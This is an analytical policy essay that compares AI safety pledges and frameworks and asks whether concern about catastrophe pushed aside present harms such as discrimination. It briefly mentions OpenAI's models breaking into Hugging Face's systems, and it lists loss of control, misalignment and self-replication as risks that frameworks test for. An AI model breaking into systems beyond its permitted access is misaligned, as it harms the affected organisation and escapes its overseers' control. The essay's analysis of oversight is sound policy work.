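Her theory only partly supports a broad pledge. The shock in her story is a cyberattack on power grids, so thresholds for severe risks would still be useful. But the theory adds a second reason to worry about disinformation and mass surveillance, because they might turn a week-long crisis into a permanent disaster.

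Kasirzadeh's argument adds much less for the hiring model. She acknowledges that not all social risks have existential implications, and women's lower rankings seem unlikely to contribute to the collapse of a civilisation. Someone who wants a pledge to cover hiring bias would do better to argue that discrimination is wrong in itself.

### Human rights as a common measure

One way to make that argument is through human rights. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, two legal scholars in Japan, read the Hiroshima code as a foundation for human rights, democracy and the rule of law as well as for safety. They think the G7 is well placed to provide that foundation because all its members are democracies, while not all the countries at the AI safety summits are.

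On this reading, a long list of harms makes sense because rights belong to individuals and a company can violate them by harming one person. The list can include both the leak of a single patient's medical history and an attack that kills thousands. Neither the leak nor discrimination in hiring has to be linked to catastrophe to belong on it.

Habuka and Socol de la Osa want the code to go further and promote a right to a remedy for people harmed by AI, explanations for those affected by its decisions, and safeguards for free expression. They also propose special rules for governments that use AI. The Seoul commitments include none of these measures.

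Rights can conflict, however. Habuka and Socol de la Osa support ways of tracing where online content comes from to protect against misinformation, but warn that these must not expose personal data. A dissident who posts a genuine video may have good reasons to hide its origin. The Hiroshima code lists both privacy and disinformation, but that does not settle which should take priority.

### The reply: no order of priority

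A list of every risk does not help a company decide what to do first. Suppose a developer plans to release a model in three weeks and has enough staff for four of the ten tests it would like to run. Neither Harris's statement that "we must manage all these dangers" nor the unranked concerns from Schaake's roundtable would help the developer choose which tests to run.

If a pledge doesn't rank the risks it names, the company will rank them itself. The Ada Lovelace Institute's work on testing suggests how a company might do so. Many of the evaluators it interviewed thought current practices suited companies better than the public. Within large technology firms, commercial incentives favoured tests of performance and reputational risks, even where other problems might do more harm to society. This evidence comes from critics of the narrow approach, but it supports the objection to a full-spectrum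 list quite well.

Scientists at Bletchley felt the same pressure. Participants in another roundtable, chaired by Angela McLean, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, wanted researchers to identify and concentrate on the most important questions because speed was essential, but also to spread their efforts because so much was uncertain.

The more careful opponents of the split accept that some dangers need stricter treatment than others. Kasirzadeh proposes central oversight for the most advanced AI, similar to controls on nuclear weapons, alongside a network of bodies that watch particular sectors and share what they find. Habuka and Socol de la Osa suggest that the Hiroshima code should rank AI systems by their potential for harm, as the EU's AI Act does. Unlike the Seoul approach, both proposals would still make somebody responsible for the lower-ranked harms.

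A narrow text could also state its limits more openly. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends that, if Britain starts with a narrow AI safety bill, the government should explicitly present it as one part of wider action and publish a plan for the rest. Companies could likewise state in a pledge which other promise or law covers discrimination and privacy. This would take very little effort, and a rejected job applicant would at least know where to look.

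### Three questions of fact

This dispute is partly about values, because people who agree on every fact can still disagree about how to weigh certain harm to a few against a small chance of harm to millions. But much of it depends on three questions that evidence could help answer.

The case for severe risks alone and the case for putting present harms first both rely on the assumption that attention is scarce, although they lead to opposite conclusions. Officials have limited time, newspapers have limited space, and companies have limited staff for testing. If work on pathogens takes time away from work on bias, somebody has to choose. If attention to one danger instead brings money and staff for others, the case for refusing the split becomes much stronger.

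How much the Seoul omission matters depends on whether naming a harm changes what companies do. If a company tests for bias because it signed a text that mentions bias, the omission does practical harm. If it would run the same tests anyway, or would ignore the promise, the wording matters less than either side supposes, and EPIC would be right to spend its effort on enforceable rules, whichever harms the pledge named.

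Leaving discrimination out of a pledge matters little if other law already lets a rejected job applicant get a remedy from whoever caused the bias. It matters more if the law reaches only the employer, or if nobody enforces it. The same reasoning applies to severe risks. As governments pass laws on catastrophic dangers, a pledge limited to those dangers may become redundant.

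## Whether attention to catastrophe pushed present harms aside

Critics at Bletchley feared that attention to catastrophe would crowd out attention to present harms. If it does, there should be signs of it, perhaps in what people worry about, what governments test, or what policy documents cover. *Attention on existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the opposing view that the two concerns can coexist.

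In experiments, the public kept worrying about present harms. British and American officials did drop bias or misinformation from parts of their AI work in 2025, but probably more because of politics than fear of catastrophe. The claim that attention to catastrophe pushed present harms aside is strongest for a small group of prominent texts about the most advanced models, including the Seoul commitments.

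### What alarming headlines did to public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The experiments took place in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

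One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate dangers or about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

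If talk of catastrophe distracts people, those who read the existential headlines should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did. The table shows the differences between the two groups. An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant at the 5% level after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
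|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | Not reported | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | Not reported | −0.42* | +0.11* |

Headlines about existential risk made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe, but only one result fits the critics' claim that such attention pushes present harms aside. In May, people who read those headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower than the control group did. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and it did not recur in June, when the sample was larger. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so a few chance results are to be expected.

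In June, participants also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they had read. They rated the two kinds of harm as roughly equal in potential impact.

Participants in these experiments read only five headlines in one session, which is very different from following the news for two years. The rating scales also don't force participants to choose between risks. Someone can give both bias and extinction nine out of ten, but a government with money for one more team of testers has to decide what the team will test. The researchers did ask some participants to rank risks or sign a petition, but their published test of the distraction claim relies on the ratings.

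Officials' priorities can also differ from the public's. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human traits to AI, concludes that the experiments are evidence against the idea that concern about catastrophe distracts individuals from present harms, but leave open how it affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

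### What the British institute stopped covering

Britain's AI Safety Institute is a good place to look for such an effect, because the government published the institute's remit and later changed it. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published in the month of the Bletchley summit, listed four priorities for testing. One was societal impacts, including privacy harms, biased outputs, systemic discrimination and damage to democracy. The others were dangerous uses such as cybercrime and weapons, the security of AI systems, and loss of control.

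The government expected the harms of existing systems to increase as AI spread. It planned to study them before and after a model's release, partly through incident reports, and suggested that the institute might develop ways to check training data for bias. This work would clearly have covered the biased hiring model. The government also expected the list of priorities to grow.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its remit. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would not focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech". He wrote that his department would deal with those through other work, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports people developing remedies for bias and discrimination.

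This repeated the division of labour from Bletchley, and it had the same weakness. A programme that helps willing developers fix their systems is useful, but it doesn't give the public an independent test of a leading company's next model.

It is less clear how much the institute's work changed. According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Kyle insisted that the work "won't change", even though his department said the institute would no longer focus on bias. Fortune (2025) reported that Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, told the press its focus had been on security "from the start". His claim is hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper, unless the institute had never done much about societal impacts.

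If so, the critics have a stronger case than one based on the renaming alone. Bias may have been on the list in 2023 and then received lower priority than weapons and cyberattacks in routine staffing decisions, well before any minister excluded it. A breakdown of the institute's 2024 tests and staff by subject would help settle the matter.

The new remit still covered some present harms, however. Kyle's letter listed chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, but also fraud and child sexual abuse, which already have many victims. He set up a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The institute would therefore study scams that clone a teenager's voice, but not the biased hiring model.

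The word "security" explains some of this. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) points out that English speakers use "safety" for preventing harm in general and "security" when they fear an attack. A hiring model can be biased without an attacker, but a model can also escape human control without one, and Kyle kept that risk in the remit, writing that danger might come "from the models themselves".

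Bias and freedom of speech are also both politically contentious. Hardly anyone defends fraud or child abuse, but people disagree about when a difference between groups is unfair and whether officials should have any say over what counts as misinformation. A minister who wants to avoid accusations of censorship has a reason unrelated to catastrophe to keep a testing body away from both subjects.

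The reactions don't suggest that people who worry about catastrophe got what they wanted either. The Center for AI Policy, an American group that campaigned for rules against catastrophic risks, called the change a potentially dangerous narrowing. In its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute interpreted the change as a turn towards defence, because the UK institute was working with the defence ministry's science laboratory. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who had wanted Bletchley to pay more attention to present harms, was also "deeply concerned".

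Kyle also wrote that the change brought the institute into line with what the public expected of such a body, but he gave no evidence for this. Hoes and Gilardi's participants, some of them British, considered bias and misinformation among AI's most pressing risks, although they might have wanted a different body to handle those two.

### Changes of government and disputes over speech

The order of events in Britain also counts against fear of catastrophe as the cause. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government devoted its summit to misuse and loss of control, and in the same month gave its new institute a remit that included discrimination. A Labour government more interested in economic growth excluded bias fifteen months later. If fear of catastrophe were the cause, the exclusion should have come under Sunak, when that fear was strongest in government.

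By February 2025, Donald Trump was also back in the White House. Fortune described the tone of Kyle's announcement as very similar to American calls not to be too risk-averse about AI. A few days earlier, Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the statement from that month's AI summit in Paris, and the British government had complained that the statement did not do enough to address national security. A wish to stay close to the new administration is at least as plausible a reason for Kyle's change to the remit as a sudden fear of catastrophe, though none of this proves that he made the change to please Washington.

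In July 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which recommended removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework. The framework is voluntary guidance from NIST, the US federal standards agency, on finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. The plan presented the change as a way to protect free speech and did not argue that work on misinformation was taking time away from work on weapons risks.

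The word "bias" stayed in federal policy, but its meaning changed. On the day the plan came out, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. An official following that order would look for political slant in a chatbot's answers, which is very different from comparing how a hiring model ranks men and women.

The administration was also suspicious of AI safety as a cause. In June 2025, it renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Excessive fear of catastrophe is an unlikely explanation for its choices, because it thought the previous administration had worried too much about AI's dangers.

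Work on weapons risks survived better than work on fairness. The Action Plan called for testing the most advanced models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and help with biological and chemical weapons. In both countries, severe risks had become the part of AI safety that politicians with very different views could support.

A weaker version of the crowding-out claim could still be true. Officials at Bletchley had already sorted risks into those that belonged at a safety summit and those that belonged elsewhere. Once governments treat bias as a separate subject, a later government can drop it without changing the tests for weapons risks. The sorting may have made the 2025 cuts easier, even if it did not cause them. But nobody has shown that officials would have kept bias in a more unified programme.

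### Counting the risks in policy documents

If concern about catastrophe had taken over AI policy more generally, it should dominate government documents. Hung and colleagues counted how many of 684 American federal documents, dating from January 2020 to January 2026, mentioned each of 24 risks. The documents came from AGORA, a collection of AI laws, standards and other policy texts, and the list of risks was drawn up at MIT. The table gives some of the results, with "in detail" meaning that a document set out specific measures against the risk.

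| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Share of those mentions in detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI systems and security flaws | 332 | 48.5% | 22.0% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 26.9% | 26.1% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 130 | 19.0% | 38.5% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 32.5% |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 12.7% | 42.5% |
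| Overreliance and unsafe use | 82 | 12.0% | 29.3% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 5.6% | 26.3% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5.3% | 19.4% |

Catastrophe does not dominate this collection. More than twice as many documents mention discrimination as mention AI pursuing its own goals, and those that mention discrimination are more likely to discuss it in detail. Many more documents mention privacy than dangerous capabilities. Even overreliance, which includes the emotional dependence on chatbots that all four sets of commitments left out, appears in 82 documents.

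The table omits fraud and weapons because the study's appendix swaps their definitions, so it is unclear which count belongs to which risk. The counts are 160 and 112, and neither would change the overall pattern.

But the study treats six years as a single period, so it cannot show a trend. The share of documents mentioning discrimination could have fallen from a quarter in 2022 to a tenth in 2024, and the total would look the same as if the share had held steady. A proper test of the crowding-out claim would require sorting the documents by date and checking whether mentions of bias fell as mentions of catastrophe rose.

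The count also gives every document equal weight, so an enacted text about a hydrology research fellowship at the National Weather Service counts as much as a major executive order. A language model classified the documents, and researchers are still checking how reliable its classifications are, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*.

*Most AI governance doesn't govern*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gets a very different result from a smaller count. It scores 21 prominent laws, declarations and company policies on 29 types of risk. A risk gets 0 if a text never mentions it, 1 for a mention, 2 for specific provisions and 3 for provisions with enforcement. Alignment and control risks average 1.04, human and societal risks 0.35, and economic risks 0.30.

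The gap is widest in the companies' frameworks. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's each score 2.3 on alignment and control but 0.3 on human and societal risks. The EU's AI Act scores 1.3 on alignment and control, so the companies' voluntary policies go further than the law on that subject.

The two counts disagree largely because they cover different documents. AGORA aims to include most federal texts on AI, whereas the smaller count covers texts chosen partly for their relevance to the most advanced systems. One person assigned the scores. The examples given of neglected social risks are lost jobs and declining human skills, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a text ignores discrimination.

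According to the post, texts about frontier AI concentrate on risks that developers can address by testing models and publishing the results, because developers already know how to do both. Protecting workers from automation would need labour ministries and welfare systems to act together, which few AI policies can arrange. This explanation also differs from crowding out, because under it officials and companies might neglect job losses just as much if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

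Together, the counts suggest that present harms remained a substantial part of AI policy as a whole, but not of the texts written mainly for the leading developers. The difference matters for holding those developers to account, because a mention of discrimination in a federal training programme doesn't commit OpenAI to anything.

### Whether later summit texts widened again

Later summits did not continue steadily in the direction set at Seoul. The texts that followed became broader and then narrow again.

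| Text | Who made the promises | Social harms and effects named | Severe risks named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Governments | Damage to the integrity of information, effects on work, market concentration, energy use | None in particular |
| New Delhi commitments, February 2026 | Companies | Effects on jobs and skills, performance across languages | None |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Governments and companies | None | Cyber misuse, CBRN, misalignment, loss of control |

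About 60 countries and organisations supported the Paris statement of February 2025 on inclusive and sustainable AI. It mentioned gender equality and intellectual property as well as the subjects in the table. Most of these subjects had been missing from the companies' promises at Seoul, but the statement placed no new duties on developers because its signatories were governments.

The next summit, in New Delhi, also produced a declaration by governments. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* reports that more than 90 countries and international organisations endorsed it. The declaration's main theme was sharing AI's benefits widely.

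At India's AI Impact Summit, companies made a separate pair of promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. One was to publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their systems, as Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports. This was meant to provide evidence about jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. A company whose figures showed that its model was replacing junior accountants would keep this promise by publishing those figures, even if it did nothing for the accountants.

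The other promise was to strengthen tests of AI in different languages and settings, which comes closer to the concerns about fairness that the Seoul commitments left out. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* lists four Indian participants, Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket, alongside the global companies. If a medical chatbot gives good advice in English and poor advice in Hindi, that is unequal performance across groups, which is on MIT's list of risks. But a hiring model can work well in every language and still discriminate against women.

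The New Delhi commitments widened the subject but did not restore the promises on bias and privacy from the White House text. They dealt mainly with who would benefit from AI and how it would affect work, which were priorities for the host country.

By contrast, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 commits governments and companies to a common framework for testing frontier models, according to the text reproduced in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They are to focus on dangerous misuse, "including in the cyber and CBRN domains", and on risks from autonomy or misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), including loss of control. The text also supports sharing information about "serious cyber and AI control incidents".

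The call does not mention bias, discrimination, privacy, disinformation or children. It is as narrow as the Seoul commitments in that respect, but it is much clearer about what it covers, which clearly includes biological weapons.

Developers also make a broader promise to disclose their models' "capabilities, limitations, and known risks", whether or not those risks are severe. A developer that tested its hiring model and found that it disadvantaged women would arguably have to disclose this. But the commitments do not require such a test, and a developer that never ran one would have nothing to disclose.

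The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) counted six countries and ten companies, and noted that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) reported that the call remained open to new signatories, which may explain the difference. The Dutch list includes Britain, which had refused to sign the broader Paris statement 21 months earlier.

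Hugging Face also signed, four months after OpenAI's models had broken into its systems, so speculation about the future does not fully explain the call's narrow scope. But the claim that attention to catastrophe crowds out present harms still fits this kind of text better than it fits public opinion or federal policy. The promise leading developers made in Paris to manage the risks of their most advanced models again omitted discrimination, and the New Delhi commitments from nine months earlier did not cover it either.

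## Whether companies act on the harms a text names

The Seoul commitments left out discrimination, but this hardly matters if companies ignore the wording of their promises. The evidence is too weak to settle how much naming a harm changes what companies do, but it does show that they don't always act on the harms a text names. Several companies published no evidence of testing for dangers on the White House list, while others addressed harms that no government text had asked them to test for. Companies seem to have responded more reliably when a text asked for a specific document by a set date.

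### Scores for the White House promises

Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on each. They counted only evidence that the companies themselves had made public by the end of 2024, and judged each company mainly by its flagship model. Two researchers scored every item independently. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest at 13%.

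That average is weak evidence about harms, because most of the indicators cover other matters, such as rewards for finding flaws. It is also slightly inflated, because eight companies whose flagship models produce no sound or images automatically got all four points for labelling such content. Without those points, the average would be 50%.

Five of the indicators bear directly on the harms in the text.

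| Indicator | What a company had to show | Companies that did, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming coverage | Tests for every danger on the White House list | 2 |
| Safety evaluations | Published tests for severe risks, such as CBRN or child safety | 5 |
| Societal risks | A public account of the model's effects, such as bias | 7 |
| Privacy | Steps to reduce privacy risks from the model or from stored user data | 10 |
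| Child protection | Work against child sexual abuse material, for instance with a specialist organisation | 11 |

The red-teaming indicator required evidence on five separate dangers, while a company could pass on child protection through a partnership, so the results don't show that companies care more about children than about weapons. Meta passed through a partnership, although Wang and colleagues point out that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The privacy results are also odd, since Apple passed and Anthropic, which had the second-highest score overall, did not.

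Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed on red-teaming coverage. Amazon described tests for fairness and privacy, and Meta described tests for weapons and privacy violations, but neither gave evidence of testing for self-replication. Microsoft's testing tool also left it out. Google covered CBRN and societal risks but not what happens when a model uses other software, which was also on the list. Nvidia published too little on CBRN and cyberattacks. The researchers did not record bias as the gap for any of these five companies.

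The White House commitments named self-replication, but three of the largest signatories published no sign of testing for it. They may have tested for it privately, since they had promised to run the tests but not to describe all of them publicly. Nvidia could also argue that the risk did not apply to it, because the September text it signed covers these dangers only where relevant.

The promise on public reporting is a fairer test, because its purpose was publication. The companies promised to report their models' capabilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, and societal risks such as effects on fairness and bias. All 16 companies reported capabilities, but only seven reported on societal risks. The same sentence named both, so the wording cannot explain the difference, but commercial interest probably can. Wang and colleagues note that the market rewards companies for describing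 what their models can do, whereas a poor result on a bias test might put customers off.

### Why discrimination has no score of its own

The study has no score for research on discrimination, although the White House text appears to promise such research. The heading of the seventh promise mentions "avoiding harmful bias and discrimination", but the sentence beneath it, where companies "commit generally" to act, leaves discrimination out and lists trust and safety teams, AI safety research, privacy and the protection of children. Wang and colleagues turned those four items into indicators.

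Adobe had done research on fairness in AI, which the heading plainly covers, but the researchers gave the company no point because they did not count this work as AI safety research. Adobe would probably have earned a point under an indicator that followed the heading.

Discrimination appears elsewhere in the scoring, as one of the five dangers for red-teaming and as an example of a societal risk. But a company could get the point for reporting on societal risks without covering discrimination. Amazon got the point for tests on hate speech, political misinformation and extremism, and OpenAI for assessing CBRN risks and effects on different occupations. In explaining their scores, the researchers mention bias or discrimination for only two of the seven companies that passed, Anthropic and Cohere, though some of the others may also have reported on it.

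The rest of the research promise was about as hard to score. Wang and colleagues found nothing in the text that defined satisfactory progress on privacy or protecting children, and they gave credit for fairly modest steps. They came to doubt whether such general commitments mean much. They recommend that future texts state both a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. For the hiring model, a company might commit to publishing how the model ranks matched applications from men and women, instead of promising to do research on bias.

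### Bias and weapons in system cards

A system card, or model card, is a developer's published report on a model's tests and limits. The notes behind the 2024 scores let readers compare four companies' reports on their flagship models at the time.

| Model | Bias | Dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Tests for discrimination and stereotypes | Tests for CBRN, cyberattacks and self-replication |
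| Meta's Llama 3.3 | Nothing on fairness or bias | Tests for CBRN and cyberattacks, and for child safety |
| Cohere's Command R+ | Results of a test for bias and toxic language | Nothing on CBRN |
| Microsoft's Phi-4 | No account of societal risks | Safety tests, but none for CBRN |

All four companies had promised the White House that they would report on bias and, as far as they responsibly could, on dangerous capabilities, but their reports were quite different. Meta's and Cohere's were almost opposites, perhaps because of their businesses. Meta lets anyone download Llama's weights and cannot take them back, so a weapons risk would be permanent. Cohere sells to businesses, which are more likely to encounter a biased answer than a user planning a biological attack.

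Meta's omission comes closest to a broken promise. The company could still argue that the July text did not cover Llama 3.3 because the model was not powerful enough. Microsoft could make the same argument about Phi-4 with more justification, since Phi-4 is a small model.

These reports are now two years old, and companies now test for more risks. OpenAI, for example, tested GPT-6 Astra for self-harm, risks to teenagers and unauthorised purchases, none of which is on the White House testing list. OpenAI evidently had other reasons to run these tests, such as the risk of scandal or of losing customers.

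### Self-reports under the Hiroshima code

The Hiroshima code names more harms than the other texts, so reports under it should provide the best evidence of whether companies act on the harms named. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), an analysis for the OECD, draws preliminary insights from the reports of 20 organisations in various countries and sectors. It examines their answers by type of practice, including how they identify risks, govern themselves and authenticate content. A count of how many organisations test for bias, disinformation or threats to privacy would be more useful here.

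Even that count would rest on unverified answers, and an organisation with little to report can stay out of the scheme. The first reports also came 18 months after the code, so there is no earlier set to compare them with. If a company wrote that it tests for bias, readers could not tell whether it had started because of the code or years before it.

### Which harms the safety frameworks cover

The Seoul commitments let companies choose which severe risks to cover, so the companies' safety frameworks show which harms they pick when a text names none. The table shows how many of the 12 frameworks on METR's December 2025 list cover each harm.

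| Harm | Frameworks that cover it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 |
| Cyberattacks using AI | 11 |
| Automated AI research, autonomy or loss of control | 8 |
| Manipulation | 2 |
| Discrimination | 2 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 1 |
| Privacy violations | 0 |

The companies largely agreed on weapons and cyberattacks without any official list. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe much the same pattern, though they also credit G42's framework with covering autonomy and manipulation. They found that only two companies' frameworks address unlawful discrimination at scale or child sexual exploitation. NVIDIA's covers discrimination, and Cohere's covers both. Bengio and colleagues add that the frameworks put less emphasis on unlawful surveillance and nonconsensual sexual imagery, although both are prominent risks.

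In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) judged the same 12 companies' documents for SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave firm promises more credit than phrases like "we may consider". The median score was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. G42, whose framework SaferAI had helped to write, came third.

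The standard was deliberately high, but a company could have scored 54% by adopting the best existing passage on each criterion from its rivals' frameworks.

Most of the companies did not explain their choice of harms. Nine of the 12 covered between two and four areas, drawn from cyberattacks, CBRN, manipulation and loss of control. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining what they had left out. OpenAI and Meta both publish a test for deciding which risks to include, but Stelling and colleagues found that neither explains how the excluded risks fail it. Cohere was more open than most, saying it excluded nuclear and radiological risks and self-replication because it considered the research on them immature.

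In its criteria, SaferAI suggests four areas that a framework should cover but leaves out discrimination, so Cohere and NVIDIA gained little from naming it. This omission does not account for Cohere's last place, since Cohere also scored only 7% on governance, where the choice of harms hardly matters.

Stelling and colleagues also checked whether companies had ways to discover kinds of risk they had not thought of, and no company scored above 10%. This is a particular weakness under the Seoul commitments, which name no harms and so rely on companies to notice new ones. A company that started by testing for weapons and hacking risks could keep testing for only those two while its customers reported other harms.

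Several of the frameworks have changed since these studies. Anthropic's has moved from version 2.2 to version 3.4, according to METR's *Published company policies*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. Some still lacked numerical thresholds or properly independent audits. The counts above therefore describe late 2025, and the SaferAI scores do not apply to the newer documents.

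### The two frameworks that name discrimination

NVIDIA's framework took effect in August 2025 and Cohere's in February 2025, and neither company appears to have replaced its document since. NVIDIA's, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), lists "at-scale discrimination" as one of four hazards that frontier models may present, along with cyberattacks, CBRN and manipulation.

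NVIDIA gives each hazard a score by multiplying three numbers, each no higher than 4, so the maximum is 64:

- *Likelihood* runs from 1 for a very low probability to 4 for a high one.
- *Severity* is the sum of a number for how long the harm lasts and a number for how suddenly it starts.
- *Observability* is the sum of a number for how hard the harm is to detect and a number for how hard it is to predict.

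Suppose a model used for hiring is very likely to be biased (4). The harm to applicants is permanent (2) but builds up gradually (0.5), and it is hard to detect (1) and spread uniformly (1). The score is 4 × (2 + 0.5) × (1 + 1) = 20. An engineered epidemic might have a very low probability (1) and the worst possible values for everything else, so it would score 1 × 4 × 4 = 16. The inputs are guesses, but no hazard with a very low probability can score more than 16.

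The hiring model ranks higher because NVIDIA's formula leaves out the number of victims. An epidemic that killed millions would score the same as one that killed a hundred, if both were equally sudden, lasting and hard to foresee. OpenAI takes nearly the opposite approach, starting from the scale of the harm and excluding slow harms that people can remedy. Neither method seems right for both cases, because NVIDIA's gives too little weight to mass death and OpenAI's gives none to a bias that thousands of employers could spread.

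A high score does not commit NVIDIA to any particular response. Simkin and colleagues consider it infeasible to require specific safeguards across all the company's models, so engineering teams choose their own. In their one worked example, blocking toxic prompts, limiting how fast people can use the model, and adding a watermark cut the risk of disinformation from 49 to 5. The formula cannot produce 49, so the example was probably an illustration and not a real assessment. Riskier products get closer oversight. A frontier model would need a detailed assessment and approval from an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee, but according to the framework, NVIDIA was not developing any frontier models at the time.

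METR found capability thresholds, which give the Seoul commitments most of their force, in nine of the 12 frameworks, but not in Cohere's or NVIDIA's. It also found no conditions in either for holding back a release, though NVIDIA's has some for halting development. In late 2025, then, none of the frameworks that named discrimination had capability thresholds.

### What companies would have done anyway

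A company that tests for bias after promising to do so might have run the same tests without the promise. The White House scores cannot show whether the promise made a difference, because Wang and colleagues scored companies only once and included only those that had signed. Their search also went back to the start of 2023, six months before the first companies made their promises, and some of the evidence is older. The source for Salesforce's point on child protection, for example, dates from 2019, four years before the company signed.

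The seven companies that accepted the firmer July wording averaged 69%, while the eight that accepted the softer September wording averaged 45%. The wording might explain the gap, but so might the companies' money. Six of the July companies are large or well-funded developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and those six averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, signed the same July text but scored 37%, below the September average. One company is weak evidence, but Inflection's score fits the researchers' guess that the promises simply matched what most of the July group already did.

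A second comparison, using the companies' safety frameworks, gives only weak evidence that naming a harm leads companies to act on it. Of the 12 companies with frameworks, eight had signed the White House text, which names bias, and four had not. The only two that cover discrimination, Cohere and NVIDIA, had both signed, but the other six signatories left it out. If two of the 12 companies had included discrimination for reasons unrelated to the White House text, there would still have been a 42% chance that both were signatories.

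Cohere and NVIDIA also give other reasons for their choices. When it announced its framework, Cohere (2025) stressed real-world risks and the needs of business customers. An employer that uses Cohere's model to sort job applications could face a discrimination claim, so Cohere has a commercial reason to test for bias regardless of which commitments it has signed. NVIDIA bases its list of hazards on its own principles for trustworthy AI, which it derives from human rights and law. Cohere does describe its framework as part of several industry commitments, so they may have influenced the document without determining which harms it names.

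There is better evidence that the Seoul commitments, which set a deadline for publication, led companies to write frameworks. Three companies had detailed frameworks before the summit, and twelve had them by December 2025. Stelling and colleagues note that Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed, had published none. Companies that already meant to write a framework may have been more willing to sign, and new laws probably encouraged some of the later frameworks. Still, nine new frameworks in a year and a half are unlikely to be a coincidence.

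Not every company kept the promise. METR listed 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI as having published nothing. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

Companies do not always follow the frameworks they publish. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, even though, according to Stelling and colleagues, its framework committed it to sharing test results. An earlier draft of the framework had set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, published a month after the model's release, left them out. xAI had itself chosen to name cyberattacks, so the problem in this case was not a failure to name the harm.

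A better study would compare the same companies' reports from before and after July 2023, one harm at a time. Tests for bias may have become more common since then, but so may tests for emotional dependence on chatbots, a harm that none of the four texts names. If testing for bias had spread much faster, the promises might deserve some of the credit, although lawsuits and press coverage could also explain the difference. The White House did not ask companies for a follow-up report, but Wang and colleagues suggest, as a simpler step, that companies signing future pledges publish one after six months, explaining what they did about each promise and what they would have done without it.

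## Who answers for harms inside and outside the pledges

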